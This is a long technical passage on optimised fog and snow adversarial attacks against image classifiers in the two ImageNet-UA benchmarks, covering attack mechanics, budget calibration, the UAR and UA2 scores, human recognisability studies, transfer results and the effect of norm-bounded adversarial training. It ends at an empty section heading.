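The fog attack optimises the random offsets in the diamond-square algorithm. A grid with 256 points on a side has 65,535 offsets, one for every point except the corner that starts at zero. The algorithm is almost entirely sums and averages, which are easy to differentiate. Raising the centre's offset by 0.1 in the first round raises the centre by 0.1 and the midpoint of each side by 0.05, because two of the four points averaged there are copies of the centre. Later rounds spread this change across the cloud. The three offsets in the first round therefore change large areas of the fog, while each of the 49,152 in the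 last round affects one point and at most its immediate neighbours.

For snow, Kang and colleagues place flakes at random and optimise their intensity and direction. The flakes can point in different directions within one picture, whereas ImageNet-C blurs them all along the same line. Kang and colleagues report that a fast, differentiable version depends on drawing the intensities from an exponential distribution, which produces many faint flakes and a few bright ones. A likely reason is that this distribution makes the threshold unnecessary. If $X$ is exponential with rate $\lambda$, the amount by which it exceeds any threshold $t$ has the same distribution as $X$ itself:

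$$P(X > t + s \mid X > t) = P(X > s) = e^{-\lambda s}$$

A program can then draw the brightness of the surviving flakes directly and skip the step that blocks the gradient.

The revised snow attack starts from a grid of numbers that are nearly all zero and passes a filter over it, which turns each non-zero entry into a flake. PGD adjusts only the non-zero entries, so it changes the flakes' brightness but not their positions. If the filter spreads an entry over three pixels with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, raising the entry by 0.4 brightens the pixels by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The gradient for the entry is the sum of the three pixels' gradients, multiplied by the same weights.

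Kaufmann and colleagues limit the snow settings in L2 and the fog settings in L-infinity. Under an L2 limit of 3, an attacker could raise nine settings by 1 each or a single setting by 3, so the snow attack can concentrate on a few damaging flakes. An L-infinity limit caps each fog setting separately, so raising one setting less doesn't let the attacker raise another more.

### Two benchmarks called ImageNet-UA

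The two versions share a name and a title, so a paper that reports ImageNet-UA results has to specify which version it used. The revised version also appears under another title, *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

| | First version (2019 to 2020) | Revised version (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the score | 6 | 8 core attacks |
| Further attacks | L-infinity and L2, for comparison | 11 extras |
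| New attacks | 4 | 18, including those 4 |
| Fog | In the score | An extra |
| Snow | In the score | A core attack |
| Main data | ImageNet-100, every tenth ImageNet class | All of ImageNet |
| Attacker's goal | One chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |

The four new attacks in the first version are fog, snow, a change to the compressed JPEG encoding, and striped "Gabor" noise. Its score covers these four plus L1 and elastic warping. The revised version has nineteen attacks, of which only elastic warping comes from other researchers. Its eight core attacks are snow, JPEG, Gabor, elastic warping, pixelation, wood grain, coloured glitches and kaleidoscope-like polygons.

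Fog has become less prominent in these tests. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI recommended starting with fog, L1, elastic and a form of JPEG. Kaufmann and colleagues chose their core attacks for diversity and for effectiveness across model sizes, and they offer eleven extra attacks for tuning defences and for fuller tests. Snow is a core attack and fog is an extra, so a revised score gives snow a weight of one eighth and fog none. The designer of a defence may also have tuned it on fog. Anyone who claims robustness to optimised fog needs a separate fog result.

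The code repository for the first version provides calibrated fog and snow attacks only for ImageNet-100, while the revised version also gives settings for both attacks on CIFAR-10.

### What optimisation adds

Kaufmann and colleagues tested snow with and without optimisation on 1,000 pictures. ResNet-50 labelled 75.2% of the clean pictures correctly and 74.8% of those with random flakes, but only 3.1% after PGD had adjusted the flakes. ViT-small and ConvNeXt-V2-tiny were more accurate than ResNet-50 under random flakes, at 78.6% and 81.4%, but fell to 0.8% and 0.6% under optimised ones.

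In the paper's main results, ResNet-50 scores 0.1% under optimised snow, compared with 3.1% in the 1,000-picture test. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since it is only about half a point for the smaller test. That test evidently used a weaker attack. ResNet-50 also did better there on every other core attack except JPEG, which reduced it to zero both times, and averaged 13.2% over the eight attacks instead of 1.6%. The main results use 100 PGD steps for snow and the middle of three distortion levels, but Kaufmann and colleagues don't give the level for the smaller test. Comparing 74.8% with 3.1% gives a better measure of the effect of optimisation, because both figures come from 1,000-picture tests with the same clean accuracy.

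The random flakes in this comparison may be much fainter than the budget allows. They are only the starting point of the attack and lower ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.4 points, whereas the random snow in ImageNet-C lowers the same kind of network's accuracy to 32% on average. PGD may therefore do part of its damage by making the snow heavier, and only part by choosing which flakes to brighten. Random flakes at the full budget would be a cleaner control.

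The first version offers some evidence that heaviness isn't the main cause, since the optimised flakes in its examples are fainter than the random ones. But these are only a few pictures, each optimised towards one chosen wrong label, not an average over a test set. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which attacks classifiers of aerial and satellite photographs, separates thickness from optimisation more clearly. It sets how strongly the fog covers the picture separately from the number of optimisation steps, and it includes unoptimised fog for comparison. ImageNet-UA's tables of transferred and unoptimised attacks cover only the core attacks, so they don't include this comparison for fog.

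Modern networks do somewhat better than ResNet-50 under optimised snow, although none of those in the table, all trained without adversarial attacks, does well.

| Model | Clean | Optimised snow |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6% | 3.0% |
| Swin-base | 85.3% | 4.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 0.7% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, more training data | 87.3% | 4.0% |
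| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 14.2% |

*Main results of the revised version, at medium distortion. CutMix pastes patches of one training picture into another.*

DINOv2's lead may not be real. Under a small L-infinity budget, its accuracy was 15.3% against PGD but fell to 0.0% when Kaufmann and colleagues used stronger attacks from AutoAttack. The snow attack also relies on PGD, so a better optimiser might remove much of the 14.2%. The objects are usually still recognisable through the snow. In a multiple-choice test, human raters labelled 90.0% of the snowy pictures correctly, compared with 95.4% of the clean ones.

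Training methods that help with random corruptions give little protection once an attacker optimises the corruptions. Kaufmann and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C and on the eight core attacks, first with random settings and then with optimised ones.

| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) | Random settings | Optimised settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
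| AugMix | 65.7% | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1% | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2% | 59.9% | 4.8% |

*The last two columns give mean accuracy over the eight core attacks. AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture, DeepAugment distorts pictures with neural networks, and Mixup blends pairs of pictures.*

DeepAugment lowers the mCE by nearly 16 points. It adds 5 points of accuracy under random settings but only 1.4 points under optimised ones. Mixup helps least on ImageNet-C and most against the optimised attacks.

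### Why random search finds so little

An attacker without gradients could draw many random snowfalls and keep the most damaging one. Kaufmann and colleagues tried a random search of this type with 1,000 attempts per picture. Average accuracy was 74.1% under random search and 7.2% under gradient search. They don't name the model, but it is probably not the ResNet-50 from the 1,000-picture test. A single random draw of each attack reduced that network's average accuracy to 56.4%, and the worst of 1,000 similar draws could not leave it higher.

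Gradients matter so much because the effects of random changes to many settings mostly cancel out. Suppose that 10,000 settings each raise or lower the loss by one unit, independently of the others. A random draw typically changes the loss by about √10,000 = 100 units, and the best of 1,000 draws raises it by about 320. An attacker who knows the gradient can set them all in the harmful direction and raise the loss by 10,000. Real losses are not sums of independent effects, but random search faces the same problem in the fog attack, which has over 65,000 offsets.

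The same reasoning explains how faint optimised snow can do more harm than heavy random snow. The optimised flakes all push the classifier towards the same error, while the effects of random flakes partly cancel out.

### Snow optimised against another classifier

Attackers often don't have the weights of the classifier they want to mislead. In a transfer attack, they optimise the snow against a different network and hope it works on the target too. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on the same 1,000 pictures.

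| Snow optimised against | Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Accuracy of ViT-small | Accuracy of ConvNeXt-V2-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (random flakes) | 74.8% | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| ResNet-50 | **3.1%** | 55.5% | 65.2% |
| ViT-small | 38.1% | **0.8%** | 65.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 32.1% | 50.2% | **0.6%** |
| Swin-small, adversarially trained | 29.2% | 44.2% | 63.6% |

*Bold figures are attacks on the network used for the optimisation.*

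Snow optimised against a different network is much weaker than snow optimised against the target itself, but it still lowers accuracy far more than random flakes do. ResNet-50 is the most vulnerable of the three and loses about half or more of its accuracy to snow made for any other network. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny loses 16 to 18 points whichever network the attacker used.

The snow made for the adversarially trained Swin-small transfers best to all three. One explanation is that a robust network relies on features that other networks share, so an attack on it has to damage those features. A simpler explanation is that this snow is heavier. OpenAI's announcement notes that an attack with a large budget uses all of it only against a strong defence, and shows the same attack distorting a picture more as the defence gets stronger. Heavier snow would harm every classifier, even one that shared no weakness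 with the network under attack. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to shuffle the optimised brightness values among the flakes. If the shuffled snow did as much damage to other networks, the transfer would come from the amount of snow rather than its pattern.

### Weather that no attacker controls

Nobody can set the brightness of individual snowflakes over a road or adjust 65,535 properties of a fog bank. An attacker who edits image files can add any fog they like, but has little reason to use only fog when other edits would also preserve the content. *fakeWeather* (2022) tests something closer to what a person could do, using masks that imitate rain, snow and hail on a camera lens. The masks are designed from the image size alone, without access to the classifier, and they misled CIFAR-10 networks in 30% to 82.5% of cases. The tests added the masks to image files,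 although somebody might stick a similar pattern on a real lens.

Making the weather look more real doesn't make it easier to control. Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023), in *Distracting Downpour*, attack networks that estimate motion between two video frames, and they call bad weather a much more realistic threat than small pixel changes. They place each flake in a three-dimensional scene, let it pass behind objects and keep its movement consistent between frames, then optimise its position, colour and transparency. An ordinary renderer would hide a flake completely as soon as it moved behind an object, which would leave the attacker without a gradient. They use a smooth visibility curve instead:

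$$V = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(d - D)}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the flake and $D$ the distance to the object. The final picture uses $\beta = 250$, and the gradient calculation uses $\beta = 30$. A flake 0.05 units behind an object is practically invisible in the picture but has a visibility of 0.18 in the gradient calculation, so the optimiser can still move it forward.

Schmalfuss and colleagues rate the fog and snow of Kang and colleagues as only moderately realistic. They describe their own optimised weather as visually indistinguishable from weather drawn without optimisation, and find that it especially harms networks that resist small pixel changes well. However, the attacker must be able to position every flake, and the method needs the depth of the whole scene, which their video dataset provides and ImageNet does not.

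Kang and colleagues defend the fog attack as a stress test, with self-driving cars as their example. No attacker has to exist for this argument to work. Let $Q$ be any distribution of weather settings within the limit. For each picture,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(A(x,\delta)) = y\} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim Q}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(A(x,\delta)) = y\}\big]$$

True worst-case accuracy is a lower bound on average accuracy, however often each kind of weather occurs. A random test gives no such guarantee for conditions its designers didn't sample. *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness* also criticises random weather tests as uninformative about the worst case, and proposes a standard worst-case test using physics simulators of rain and snow.

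Passing this test is evidence of robustness only to weather that the program can generate, and ImageNet-style fog leaves out the effect of distance. That evidence also depends on the attack finding the worst settings, and PGD may miss them. Kang and colleagues found little difference between 50 and 200 steps, but an early version of their paper cites a defence that looked robust until other researchers ran the attack for a million steps.

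A bad score is harder to interpret than a good one, because optimised snow shows that a harmful snowfall exists but not how often one would occur. The random search gives a rough idea of how often. If the classifier labels a picture correctly in all of 1,000 independent random draws, its failure rate on that picture is probably below 0.3%. Assuming that both searches covered the same settings, the gap between 74.1% and 7.2% means that in about two thirds of cases a harmful setting existed but was too rare for the random search to find. Whether such rare failures matter depends on the use. One error in 10,000 pictures is negligible for someone sorting holiday photographs, but for a car camera that records 30 frames a second, it means an average of one error every six minutes or less.

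## Choosing how strong the fog and snow may be

Anyone running a fog or snow attack has to choose a budget, and that choice can affect the score more than the defence does. Every classifier looks robust under very light fog and hopeless under very heavy fog. The two versions of ImageNet-UA handle this differently, and papers that borrow their attacks sometimes use their own budgets.

### Why a single budget misleads

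Kang and colleagues illustrate the problem using Elastic, an attack that warps a picture. Its budget limits how many pixel widths each pixel may move. The program then smooths the movements so that neighbouring pixels shift together. They ran Elastic at a range of budgets against a ResNet-50 trained on L2 attacks. The network seemed well defended at small budgets but failed at large ones, which showed that its robustness to L2 attacks had not carried over to Elastic.

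Small distortions barely test a defence. At 0.25, the smallest Elastic size in the benchmark, a pixel moves by at most a quarter of its width. A network trained on Elastic classifies 85.9% of these images correctly, about the same as an ordinary network on clean images. At 16, the largest size, a network trained the same way gets only 22.5% right.

A budget can also be too large to be informative. At the largest budget for the benchmark's JPEG attack, even networks trained on that attack are right only 1.1% of the time, so a good defence would score nearly the same as a useless one.

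### Calibration in the first version

To put different attacks on a common scale, Kang and colleagues measure how well a defender could do who knew the attack in advance. They call this the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. For an attack $A$ at size $\varepsilon$, they take networks $M_{\varepsilon'}$ that trained on $A$ at various sizes $\varepsilon'$, attack each of them at $\varepsilon$, and keep the best accuracy:

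$$\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon) = \max_{\varepsilon'} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon, M_{\varepsilon'})$$

The training size may differ from the test size because this sometimes gives a better result. The network is always a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, the benchmark's hundred-class subset of ImageNet. The calibration then takes four steps:

1. Find the smallest size worth testing, ε-min. This is the largest size at which a network trained on the attack does about as well as an ordinary network does on clean pictures. On ImageNet-100, that means within 3 points of 87%.
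2. Find the largest size, ε-max. This is the smallest size that either pushes the trained network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
3. Start at ε-min and keep doubling until ε-max, computing the ATA at every size.
4. From these candidates, choose the six sizes whose ATA values, taken in order, lie closest to those of the L-infinity attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 out of 255. Closeness here means the smallest sum of absolute differences.

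For Gabor, the attack that adds striped noise, the candidate sizes double from 6.25 to 3200. This gives ten candidates and 210 ways to pick six of them. Without a fixed rule for the choice, a tester could make an attack look strong by picking mostly large sizes, or weak by picking mostly small ones.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | |
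| L-infinity ATA | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | 362.8 |
| Fog size | 128 | 256 | 512 | 2048 | 4096 | 8192 | |
| Fog ATA | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 449.6 |
| Snow size | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 8 | |
| Snow ATA | 84.0 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 41.2 | 409.1 |

*Calibrated sizes and ATA values (in %) for ImageNet-100, first version.*

The sizes do not always double from one column to the next, because the matching step skipped 1024 for fog and 0.5 and 1 for snow. The match is good in the first four columns, where fog and snow are both within 3 points of L-infinity. In the last column the match is poor, with fog 52 points and snow 28 points above L-infinity.

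The high final ATA of fog means that a network can learn to handle even the heaviest optimised fog fairly well. Quadrupling the size from 2048 to 8192 lowers a fog-trained network's accuracy by only 3.7 points. A defence that collapses at 8192 is therefore failing at a task that another ResNet-50 can mostly do with the right training pictures. By contrast, the best trained network reaches only 12.9% against L-infinity at 32.

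It also suggests that the fog scale stops at 8192 because the pictures had begun to confuse people. A larger size with a lower ATA would have matched L-infinity better, so 8192 was presumably the largest candidate. Accuracy was still far above 25% there, which leaves confusion as the reason to stop. The same argument applies to snow, whose ATA ends at 41.2%. If the argument is right, the heaviest fog and snow in the benchmark are at or past the point where they stop preserving the content of the picture. That is awkward, because Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one that doesn't change the true label as a person sees it. They report no measurements of human accuracy at these sizes.

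For CIFAR-10, they raised the threshold from 25% to 40% because there are fewer classes to confuse. They calibrated five attacks, which don't include fog or snow.

### UAR and mUAR

The score for one attack, which Kang and colleagues call UAR, adds up a model's accuracy at the six sizes and expresses it as a percentage of the summed ATA:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

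Suppose a model's accuracies under the six fogs are 80%, 60%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 3%, which add up to 188. The ATA values for fog add up to 449.6, so the model's UAR is 100 × 188/449.6 = 41.8. The same model would have a robust accuracy of 80% if tested only at 128, and 10% if tested only at 2048.

The model with a UAR of 41.8 has a mean accuracy of 188/6 = 31.3% over the six sizes, so its UAR should not be read as an accuracy. The same six accuracies would give a UAR of 46.0 under snow and 51.8 under L-infinity, because the ATA values there are lower. The fog scale also gives lower scores than the L-infinity scale to defences that work only against light attacks. A model scores 67 against L-infinity but only 55 against fog if it equals the ATA at the three lightest sizes and gets everything wrong at the other three.

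Dividing one sum by another is safer than averaging six separate ratios. At the heaviest JPEG size the ATA is 1.1%, so a model with 2.2% accuracy would have a ratio of 200%. That difference of about one picture in a hundred would change the average of the ratios a lot but would barely affect the sum.

UAR can exceed 100 because the ATA values come from ResNet-50, and a larger network could beat them. Kang and colleagues recommend keeping these values even when the model under test has another architecture, so that scores stay comparable. Fixed values also save compute, since testing a new defence requires running six attacks but not training any networks.

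The overall score is the mean over six attacks:

$$\mathrm{mUAR} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big[\mathrm{UAR}(L_1) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{Elastic}) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{JPEG}) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{Fog}) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{Snow}) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{Gabor})\big]$$

Weather makes up a third of the mean UAR. As with the mCE, the mean can still hide a weakness in fog, because a 30-point drop in fog UAR lowers the mean by only 5 points.

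### Low, medium and high in the revised version

Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the calibration against trained networks. They give each attack three levels instead.

| | Norm of the limit | Low | Medium | High | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, ImageNet | L-infinity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 80 |
| Fog, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Snow, ImageNet | L2 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 100 |
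| Snow, CIFAR-10 | L2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Pixel changes, both | L-infinity | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 50 |

*Budgets in the revised version. The last row is the ordinary norm-bounded attack, for comparison.*

These ranges are much narrower than the earlier ones. On ImageNet, the high budget is 2.3 times the low one for fog and 2.5 times for snow. In the first version, the largest size was 64 times the smallest for fog and 128 times for snow. Kaufmann's levels are therefore less likely to include a trivial or hopeless test, but they also show less of how a defence fails as the fog or snow gets stronger.

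The snow budgets for CIFAR-10 are smaller than those for ImageNet but may not be gentler. An L2 limit covers all the flakes together, and a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 49 times the area of a CIFAR-10 picture. At the same density of flakes, the ImageNet picture has 49 times as many, so its limit must be √49 = 7 times as large to allow each flake the same average change. The medium ImageNet budget of 15 would therefore correspond to about 2.1 on CIFAR-10, but the actual medium budget there is 4.

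The revised score, UA2, is the mean accuracy over the set $\mathbf{A}$ of eight core attacks, each at its own budget $\varepsilon_A$:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A \in \mathbf{A}} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, f)$$

Each level has its own UA2, and "UA2" alone means the medium one. For the DINOv2 model in the main results, the eight accuracies add up to 221.8, so their average, the UA2, is 27.7%. Accuracy on snow is 14.2%, which contributes 1.8 points of that. Random starting points make little difference. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the test of an ordinary ResNet-50 with different seeds, the standard deviation of its UA2 was only 0.1 points.

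UA2 is easier to interpret than UAR because it is the share of pictures classified correctly. But it doesn't correct for difficulty, so a low score under snow may mean that the defence is poor or that no defence could do much better at that budget. The headline figure also uses only one budget per attack, so it has the same problem as the Elastic example. Two defences can have the same accuracy under snow of 15 and very different accuracies under snow of 10 and 25. Results at the low and high levels can reveal this difference, but only if a paper reports them.

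### What people could still recognise

Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the old rule about images that confuse people with their multiple-choice test. Human raters judged clean pictures and pictures altered by each of the eight core attacks at medium strength, and could also mark a picture as too corrupted. Four raters judged each picture, and the majority answer counted.

| | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous | Remainder |
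|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Glitch (coloured bars) | 80.2% | 16.0% | 3.8% |

Snow lowered the raters' accuracy by 5.4 points, more than any other core attack except Glitch. They marked fewer snowy pictures than clean ones as too corrupted. The remaining errors are probably wrong labels, which would mean that snow rarely made people give up but fairly often made them mistake one thing for another.

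The study is good evidence that most pictures stay recognisable under medium snow, with two reservations. Raters were told that one of the listed labels was correct and were asked to avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary, which encourages guessing. Choosing from a list is also easier than choosing among an ImageNet classifier's thousand classes, so the gap between the raters' 90.0% and a classifier's accuracy somewhat overstates the difference in skill. This matters little for an ordinary ResNet-50, which scores 0.1%.

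The study left out fog, because it is one of the extra attacks, and it also left out the high budgets. Nobody has therefore shown that people can still label the pictures under optimised fog at 0.5 or snow at 25, so low accuracy at those budgets is weaker evidence against a classifier than low accuracy under snow at 15.

### Fog next to a norm-bounded attack

None of these budgets measures the change in the pixels, so it helps to convert a typical amount of fog into the norms that most defences use. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If every one of them changes by the full L-infinity budget of 4/255, the L2 size of the change is

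$$\frac{4}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$$

If fog shifts each channel value by 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, its L2 size is 0.2 × √150,528, or about 78, nearly thirteen times the most that budget allows. If 0.2 is only the average shift and the fog is patchy, the L2 size is larger, because squaring gives more weight to big changes. Even the largest L-infinity size in the first version, 32/255, allows an L2 change of no more than 49.

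A shift of 0.2 is realistic. Zhang and colleagues measured how far 500 pictures from each dataset differed from their foggy copies. One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio or PSNR, is the L2 size in another form. For $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2}$$

in decibels, so that a higher value means a smaller change and a drop of 6 decibels means that the change has doubled. An attack within 4/255 can never bring the PSNR below 36. ImageNet-C's lightest fog averages 14.4, which corresponds to an L2 change of about 74, and its heaviest averages 12.2, or about 95. On CIFAR-10-C the fogs run from about 2.7 to 9.7 in L2, while an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on such small pictures allows at most 1.74. Even the faintest standard fog on the smallest standard pictures is therefore outside the region in which most adversarial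 training takes place.

### Other ways to set the strength

*Severity* has no common meaning for fog, so "level 3" fog from one source may not be comparable to "level 3" fog from another. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three traditions. Corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C apply a program with the same settings to every picture. Image-quality datasets are meant to have steps in severity that look equal to people. Physical models are based on how light scatters in the air.

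The same fixed setting affects different images differently. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of systems that search aerial photographs for missing people, adds two safeguards. It requires each corruption to change some measurable property of the image steadily from one severity to the next, and checks this on the average over the same 20 photographs every time. A single picture may still come out worse at level 1 than at level 2. The benchmark also defines lengths, such as those of blur and streaks, per 1,000 pixels of the image's longer side, so that they grow with the picture.

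Image similarity is one way to compare different kinds of corruption. Zhang and colleagues used PSNR and SSIM, a score that compares local structure and equals 1 for identical pictures. They built six corruptions and, before testing any classifier, tuned each one so that level 1 had a PSNR near 25 and level 5 about 12 to 14. Their fog, which they took unchanged from the ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C files, doesn't fit that scale.

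| Severity of fog | PSNR, ImageNet | SSIM, ImageNet | PSNR, CIFAR-10 | SSIM, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | 0.64 | 26.2 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 0.58 | 20.3 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 0.53 | 18.0 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 0.52 | 16.6 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 0.47 | 15.1 | 0.54 |

*Similarity between clean and foggy pictures, measured by Zhang and colleagues. PSNR is in decibels.*

Measured by PSNR, fog on ImageNet at level 1 is already close to the severity that the other corruptions reach at level 5, and its five levels span only 2.2 decibels. Yet fog was the mildest corruption for one classifier on bird photographs. PSNR, like the L2 norm, overstates the severity of fog. Fog is less severe when measured by SSIM. Gaussian noise with a PSNR of 13.4 has an SSIM of 0.17, whereas fog with a slightly worse PSNR of 12.7 has an SSIM of 0.53.

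Perceptual distance goes a step further and lets a neural network judge similarity. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training that limits the attacker in this way. It runs both pictures through an image classifier, collects the values $\phi$ inside its hidden layers, and limits the distance between them:

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(\hat{x})\| \le \varepsilon$$

An advantage of such a limit is that fog, snow and pixel noise could all share one budget. But the limit is measured with a classifier, and if that classifier's hidden layers react weakly to fog, the limit will permit fog that a person finds very thick. A budget measured with one network also cannot be applied to another.

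Another option is to define an attack's strength by the damage it does to a network trained against it, as ATA does. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a leaderboard for defences against several attacks at once, runs nine types of attack at 20 sizes each and measures each attack's strength by the error of a ResNet-18 trained directly on it. It uses perceptual distance to limit one of the nine types, not as the common scale. Measuring strength by damage to a trained network is fair to attacks with very different units, but it requires training the networks, and equal damage can be impossible to achieve, as the fog row in the first version shows.

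Another option is to match the artificial weather to real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, tunes its artificial rain and snow against labelled photographs of real rain and snow. For each, it uses two measurable properties that separate bad weather from clear. Unlike the other methods, this gives an estimate of how much snow is realistic. It would not limit an attacker, who has no reason to keep to realistic amounts.

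*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* may have the simplest way to describe fog. The final picture is a weighted mix of a fog layer and the original, and the strength is the weight of the fog, between 0 and 1. On this scale, ImageNet-C's lightest fog would be 0.6 in a picture that contains white. A reader can understand this scale without knowing the code.

### Reading a reported budget

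Many researchers simply pick one or two sizes. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers of German traffic signs under fog at 256 and 512 and snow at 0.25 and 0.75. These sizes are in the lighter half of the first version's scale. Snow at 0.75 falls between the third and fourth calibrated sizes, so it has no published ATA. The signs are also only 32 pixels on a side, a size for which that version's fog and snow were never calibrated. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.4% on clean signs to 59.7% and 34.2% under the two fogs, and to 56.6% and 24.5% under the two snowfalls. The attacks were clearly strong enough to reduce accuracy, but without ATA values for traffic signs there is no way to tell how much of the loss a good defence could have prevented.

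These are the mistakes to look for in a reported budget:

- The paper doesn't name the version. "Snow at 4" is the second-heaviest of six sizes in the first version and the medium level for CIFAR-10 in the revised one.
- The number looks familiar but belongs to another program. *RESBev* (2026), which tests the vision systems of cars, sets its fog density to 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5. In the revised ImageNet-UA 0.3 is the low fog budget, and in ImageNet-C 1.5 is the weight of the lightest fog.
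- The pixel scale is missing. Kang and colleagues write an L2 budget as 4800 that Kaufmann and colleagues write as 4800/255, which is 18.8.
- The tester moved a budget from one image size to another without recalibrating it.
- All the sizes are light. Fog at 128 alone can't separate a defence that would hold at 2048 from one that would fail there.
- The score is a UAR, and the reader takes it for an accuracy. The code repository, *advex-uar*, adds to the confusion by defining UAR as a plain ratio, so that the model in the example above would score 0.418 instead of 41.8.
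- The attacker had to reach one particular wrong label, as in the first version. That is harder than causing any error at all, so accuracies come out higher than they would under the revised rules.
- The attack took too few steps to use its budget. The revised snow attack on ImageNet takes 100 steps of size 0.1. If 0.1 is the L2 length of a step, the settings can travel a distance of 10 at most, which is less than the medium limit of 15. A tester can check for this by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether accuracy falls further.

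## Whether training against norm-bounded attacks helps

Fog and snow change an image far more than the norm bounds in most adversarial training allow, so any protection has to carry over from much smaller changes. To test how well protection carries over, Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, each against one of their eight attacks at a particular size, and then ran all the attacks against them. For most attacks, they used 10 steps in training and 200 in testing.

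### L2 and L-infinity training in the first version

| Training attack and size | Clean accuracy | UAR, L-infinity | UAR, L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
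| L2, 4800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| Both, 16 and 4800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

*Results of Kang and colleagues for ResNet-50. Sizes are on the 0-to-255 scale.*

L2 adversarial training raises mUAR, the mean score over the six unforeseen attacks, from 14.0 to 50.7 and lowers clean accuracy by 10 points. Kang and colleagues report large gains against every attack except fog. The gains include Snow, Elastic and Gabor, although none of these looks like a small L2 change. If the fog score did not change, the two means imply that the other five scores rose by an average of 44 points.

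L-infinity training helps less, and too much of it does harm. The mUAR peaks at a training size of 4 and falls by more than 10 points at 32. A developer who tested only L-infinity attacks would miss this, because the UAR for L-infinity keeps rising up to size 16. Choosing 16 over 4 on that evidence would lower mUAR by about 5 points and clean accuracy by 9. Kang and colleagues think the network fits L-infinity distortions and so handles others less well. The loss of clean accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since L2 training at 4800 lowers clean accuracy even further and still gives an mUAR above 50.

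Kang and colleagues also trained networks against L2 and L-infinity attacks together, by attacking each picture in both ways and learning from whichever copy had the higher loss. This took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best mUAR by only 0.2. L2 training alone gives a UAR of about 80 against L-infinity attacks, so adding those attacks to the training helps little.

The same kind of network classifies foggy images fairly well after training on them, so the failure lies in transferring robustness from pixel attacks to fog.

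One later experiment found some transfer. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ten broad ImageNet classes, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Accuracy rose from 0.03% to 19.76% under optimised fog, and from 0.06% to 46.39% under optimised snow. They left out the heaviest attacks and let the attacker cause any error, whereas Kang and colleagues required a particular wrong label. The ordinary network in the later study therefore starts at almost zero, which makes any gain easy to see. In the first version of Kang and colleagues' paper, an ordinary ResNet-50 already has a fog UAR of 15.8, so a small improvement is easier to miss. The two studies disagree about whether norm-bounded training helps against fog at all, but in both it helps much more against snow.

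### Optimised snow in the revised version

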